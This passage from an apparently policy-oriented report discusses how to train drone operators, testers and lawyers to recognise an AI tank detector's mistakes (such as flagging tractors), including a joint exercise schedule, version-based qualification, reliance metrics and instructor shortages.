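The Marine Corps requires 20 hours in a simulator before the basic drone course, at least ten of them with the goggles that show pilots the view from the drone's camera. These hours build flying skill, but an operator of the search aircraft would need to spend some of them practising with a detector that makes mistakes, because people in the Berlin experiments learned more from failures they had experienced than from a warning. The toolkit also recommends practice with "edge cases, ambiguous cases, and outright system failures".

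The detector mistakes shown in a training simulator should come from recordings of the real detector, which might make nearly all its mistakes on tractors. If the simulator instead labelled a random 1 per cent of vehicles as tanks, trainees would also see false flags on buses and small cars. They would learn to distrust every flag a little, but not to check whether a flagged tank is really a tractor, which could save a farmer's life.

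The instructor also has to decide how often the detector's mistakes should occur. Over the smaller search area with ordinary traffic, a trainee would need more than 13 hours of flying to see ten false flags, while an instructor can show ten recorded examples in ten minutes. But a trainee who has just seen ten mistakes in a row will expect another. A sensible course would begin with a short session full of mistakes and then move to longer missions with a realistic number, including some missions with none. Some missions should also contain tanks that the detector fails to flag, since practice with one kind of error did little for the other kind in Berlin.

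### A training day with the search aircraft

People who each succeed at their own tasks can still fail to pass a warning on to one another. Bode (2026), who led the AutoPractices project, told a United Nations meeting in June that armed forces should set up documentation channels to pass knowledge, concerns and risks along the chain of command. A joint exercise can test such a channel by having each group work from the document the previous group wrote.

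Suppose three testers, a lawyer, a planner, an engineer, four operators and a commander train together for a day with three instructors. The testers receive a tank detector's results for 1,000 vehicles that are not tanks. The detector wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of them, but all ten errors were among the 50 tractors in the test. The testers don't know that the planned search area contains ten tanks and 50 tractors.

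| Time | Testers | Lawyer, planner and engineer | Operators and commander |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | Guess which of 20 flags are wrong | The same | The same |
| 09:00 | Analyse the results and write one page | Study the map and list what the detector cannot recognise | Practise aborting on a slow link |
| 11:00 | Watch silently | Write the limits and a half-page briefing, using only the testers' page | Practise finding tanks the detector has missed |
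| 13:00 | Watch the first mission | Watch the first mission | Fly it in report mode, using only the briefing |
| 14:00 | Analyse a new version of the detector | Revise the limits | Fly a second mission under an order from the instructors |
| 15:30 | Answer the operators' reports | Answer the operators' reports | Say whether the answers would help |
| 16:30 | Guess which of 20 new flags are wrong | The same | The same |

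If the testers write only "1 per cent false flags", the planner will expect 0.5 false flags and 9.5 correct ones, and the briefing will tell operators to expect about ten flags. The aircraft will produce 19.5 on average. After 20 minutes the operators will have seen about ten flags, when the briefing implied about five. If the briefing were right and flags arrived independently, ten or more would appear by then only about 3 per cent of the time. A good operator should stop and report that something is wrong, even without noticing that the vehicles are tractors.

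If the testers do break down the results by vehicle type, the planner may choose another area, and the first mission will then be uneventful. That is a success, but it leaves the operators with no mistake to catch. The instructors therefore write the order for the second mission themselves and include the misleading 1 per cent figure. They should tell the operators afterwards that their colleagues did not make this mistake, or the exercise could damage the trust it is meant to build.

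Telling the testers to watch silently at 11:00 is artificial, since in real life the planner should phone them. But it shows whether their page makes sense to a reader who can't ask questions, and most units will read it that way. The instructors can then repeat the hour with talking allowed to see how much the conversation adds.

At the end, an instructor picks one warning and follows it through every document written that day. If the warning about tractors disappeared, the exercise shows where, and it can do so before anyone is hurt. Representative Don Bacon told a hearing in 2025 that the Pentagon "often struggles with too little clarity in who is responsible for what", Military Times reported.

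### Qualifying on a version

Airline pilots have to qualify on each type of large aircraft they fly, and they take shorter "differences" training when they move to another variant of the same type. An operator's qualification on the search aircraft could likewise name the version of its detector. Somebody qualified on version 4 would have to learn what had changed before using version 5 in attack mode, but might still be allowed to use it in report mode until then.

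The comparison with pilots is imperfect because an airliner's variants change slowly, whereas engineers might retrain the detector every two weeks. If each update required a full eight-hour day of training, an operator would spend 26 days, or 208 hours, a year on it. Most updates probably need less. If four of the 26 changed the list of known failures and took four hours each, and the other 22 took 15 minutes each, the total would be 21.5 hours.

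Testers have to decide which updates are important. They can run the old and new versions on the same recordings and list every vehicle on which the two disagree. If version 5 no longer flags most tractors but has started to flag hay balers, training should use those pictures. The recordings must include places that the old test pictures did not cover.

The AutoPractices toolkit calls for training to change when a system, its interface or its purpose changes, and for testers to review and retest systems after updates. It also notes that an interface is more predictable if it doesn't constantly change. Engineers could help operators by updating the detector when necessary but keeping the abort button and warning symbols the same for a year.

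Agile Defense (2026), a company, has promised something similar for headquarters staff. It announced a $100 million agreement to develop training for two North American commands on Maven, the targeting software in use during the Minab strike, and other AI tools. Instructors are to sit beside staff while they work, and the lessons and certificates are to change as the software does. This is the vendor's description of a prototype, so it is evidence that somebody will pay for the idea but not that it works. The instructors will also build and adjust the tools for the staff they teach. They will know the current version well but may be less willing to discuss its failures, so an outsider should choose the planted errors.

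Qualification by version makes less sense for a lawyer, who may review many different weapons in a year. Instead, the lawyer's approval of a weapon could expire when an update changes the list of known failures. The lawyer would then have to confirm that the old conditions still cover the failures on the list before a unit could use attack mode.

### Measuring reliance instead of attendance

A completion record shows that a person opened a course. To find out whether an operator relies on the aircraft at the right times, an instructor needs two numbers. The first is the share of right flags that the operator approves, and the second is the share of wrong flags. Subtracting the second from the first gives a rough score for how well the operator tells them apart:

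| Operator | Right flags approved | Wrong flags approved | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 95% | 60% | 35 points |
| After training that only increased suspicion | 65% | 30% | 35 points |
| After learning which flags to doubt | 95% | 20% | 75 points |

The suspicious operator's wrong approvals fell by half, but the operator now rejects 35 per cent of the tanks and is no better than before at telling them from tractors. If a course counted only wrong approvals, this would look like a success. On a measure of the ability to tell tanks from tractors, anyone who approves everything or rejects everything scores zero.

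Certifying one person is harder. The testers' standard would require an operator to catch all 29 planted errors, mixed in with 29 correct flags. At 30 seconds per flag, the test would take about half an hour. However, an operator who catches 95 per cent of errors on average would miss at least one, and fail, about three times in four. An army that used this test to dismiss people would lose many of its good operators.

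The test is more useful for judging the course. If 30 operators each see 20 wrong flags before the course and 20 after it, instructors get 600 decisions each time, enough to detect a fairly small improvement. Individual results can show who needs another hour of practice with tractors. Instructors should repeat the test a month later with new pictures, because the benefit of seeing a failure may fade.

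Someone also has to record the results of training. The U.S. Marine Corps acknowledged in December 2025 that it had no service-wide system for simulator and flight records, so units kept each Marine's hours in a personal file. A commander cannot tell from those hours which version of a detector an operator last used, or whether the operator could spot the detector's mistakes.

### Scarce instructors

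The training day uses 14 people, including the instructors. Training 100 operators this way, four at a time, would take 25 days and 350 working days in total. The testers, the lawyer and the others might learn a great deal from attending once, but nobody could spare them for all 25 days. It would take less time to hold the joint day twice a year and give the other 92 operators only the afternoon missions, using orders saved from the joint days. With one instructor for every four operators, the whole programme would take about 86 working days.

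Even that needs instructors who know both drones and detectors, and there are few of them. An instructor for the Marine attack course needs 40 days of courses, including the operator and payload courses, plus the simulator and flying hours. DVIDS's *Marine Corps launches new drone training program* reports that two early competitions certified 19 attack drone operators and five attack drone instructors. Supplying a large force with operators would take dozens of such events, unless the new instructors spend most of their time teaching.

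Manufacturers can supply instructors faster. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Guidance for the Fielding of the Neros Archer* set out six manufacturer-led courses to certify instructors when the Corps first fielded the Archer, an attack drone made by Neros. Each course lasted five days and took at most ten students, so the plan could produce up to 60 instructors. The manufacturer's staff know the controls best and could teach people to fly the drone, but independent testers could teach how it fails, because the manufacturer has an interest in its reputation.

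Adding one day of planted failures to the 25 days of Marine operator courses would lengthen them by only 4 per cent. An instructor who teaches ten students at a time for 220 days a year could teach eight full classes, or 80 operators, with or without the extra day. It would be harder to find instructors who can plant realistic failures, because they need the testers' results to do so.

### The case for short, narrow training

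Many units need operators within weeks. The Pentagon planned to start fielding more than $1 billion worth of attack drones in March 2026 and continue for two and a half years, and units need trained operators to use them. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued in January that moving too slowly on military AI was riskier than "imperfect alignment". Longer training can also lead to deaths, because a soldier who can't get a place on a full course may have to approach a tank in person instead of using a drone.

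A long course can also be out of date before it ends. If a drone's software changes every two weeks, operators who train for twenty-five days, or five working weeks, will finish on a different version from the one they started with. Mass-produced drones may change their cameras, radios and guidance modules just as often, and a unit may receive a different model. The Marine Corps first tied training to the Archer, then replaced that training within months with courses in basic skills for many kinds of drone.

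This was a reasonable change for flying, because somebody who can land one small drone can soon learn to land another. Knowledge of a detector's mistakes transfers much less well. One model may classify tractors as tanks, while another may lose its target whenever smoke crosses the picture. A general course therefore needs a short separate lesson on each model, perhaps an hour of recorded failures and a test with new pictures. Units could give this lesson when a new batch arrives, without sending anyone back to the training school.

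Short lessons reduced errors in the laboratory, but the benefit was narrow and may not have lasted. These limits are reasons to make lessons specific and have units repeat them often. Ten half-hour lessons over a year take no more time than one five-hour session, but nobody seems to have compared the two schedules for military robots.

How much training operators need also depends on how much is delegated to the machine. An operator who picks out a tank in the video and has the drone follow it only for the last 500 metres mainly needs to know how the drone can lose the tank or start following another vehicle. A day of training may be enough for that. An operator who supervises the search aircraft in attack mode has to judge many vehicles picked by software. If a unit replaces simple drones with the search aircraft but keeps the one-day course, it delegates more without preparing its operators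 for it.

Short training is least suitable for testers and constraint-setters. Their mistakes can affect every mission, and they work with many machines, so they need general skills such as spotting what a test report leaves out. There are also far fewer of them than operators, so extending their training takes less time in total. In a force with 100 operators and ten people in the other two roles, an extra week for those ten would take 50 working days, the same as an extra half-day for every operator.
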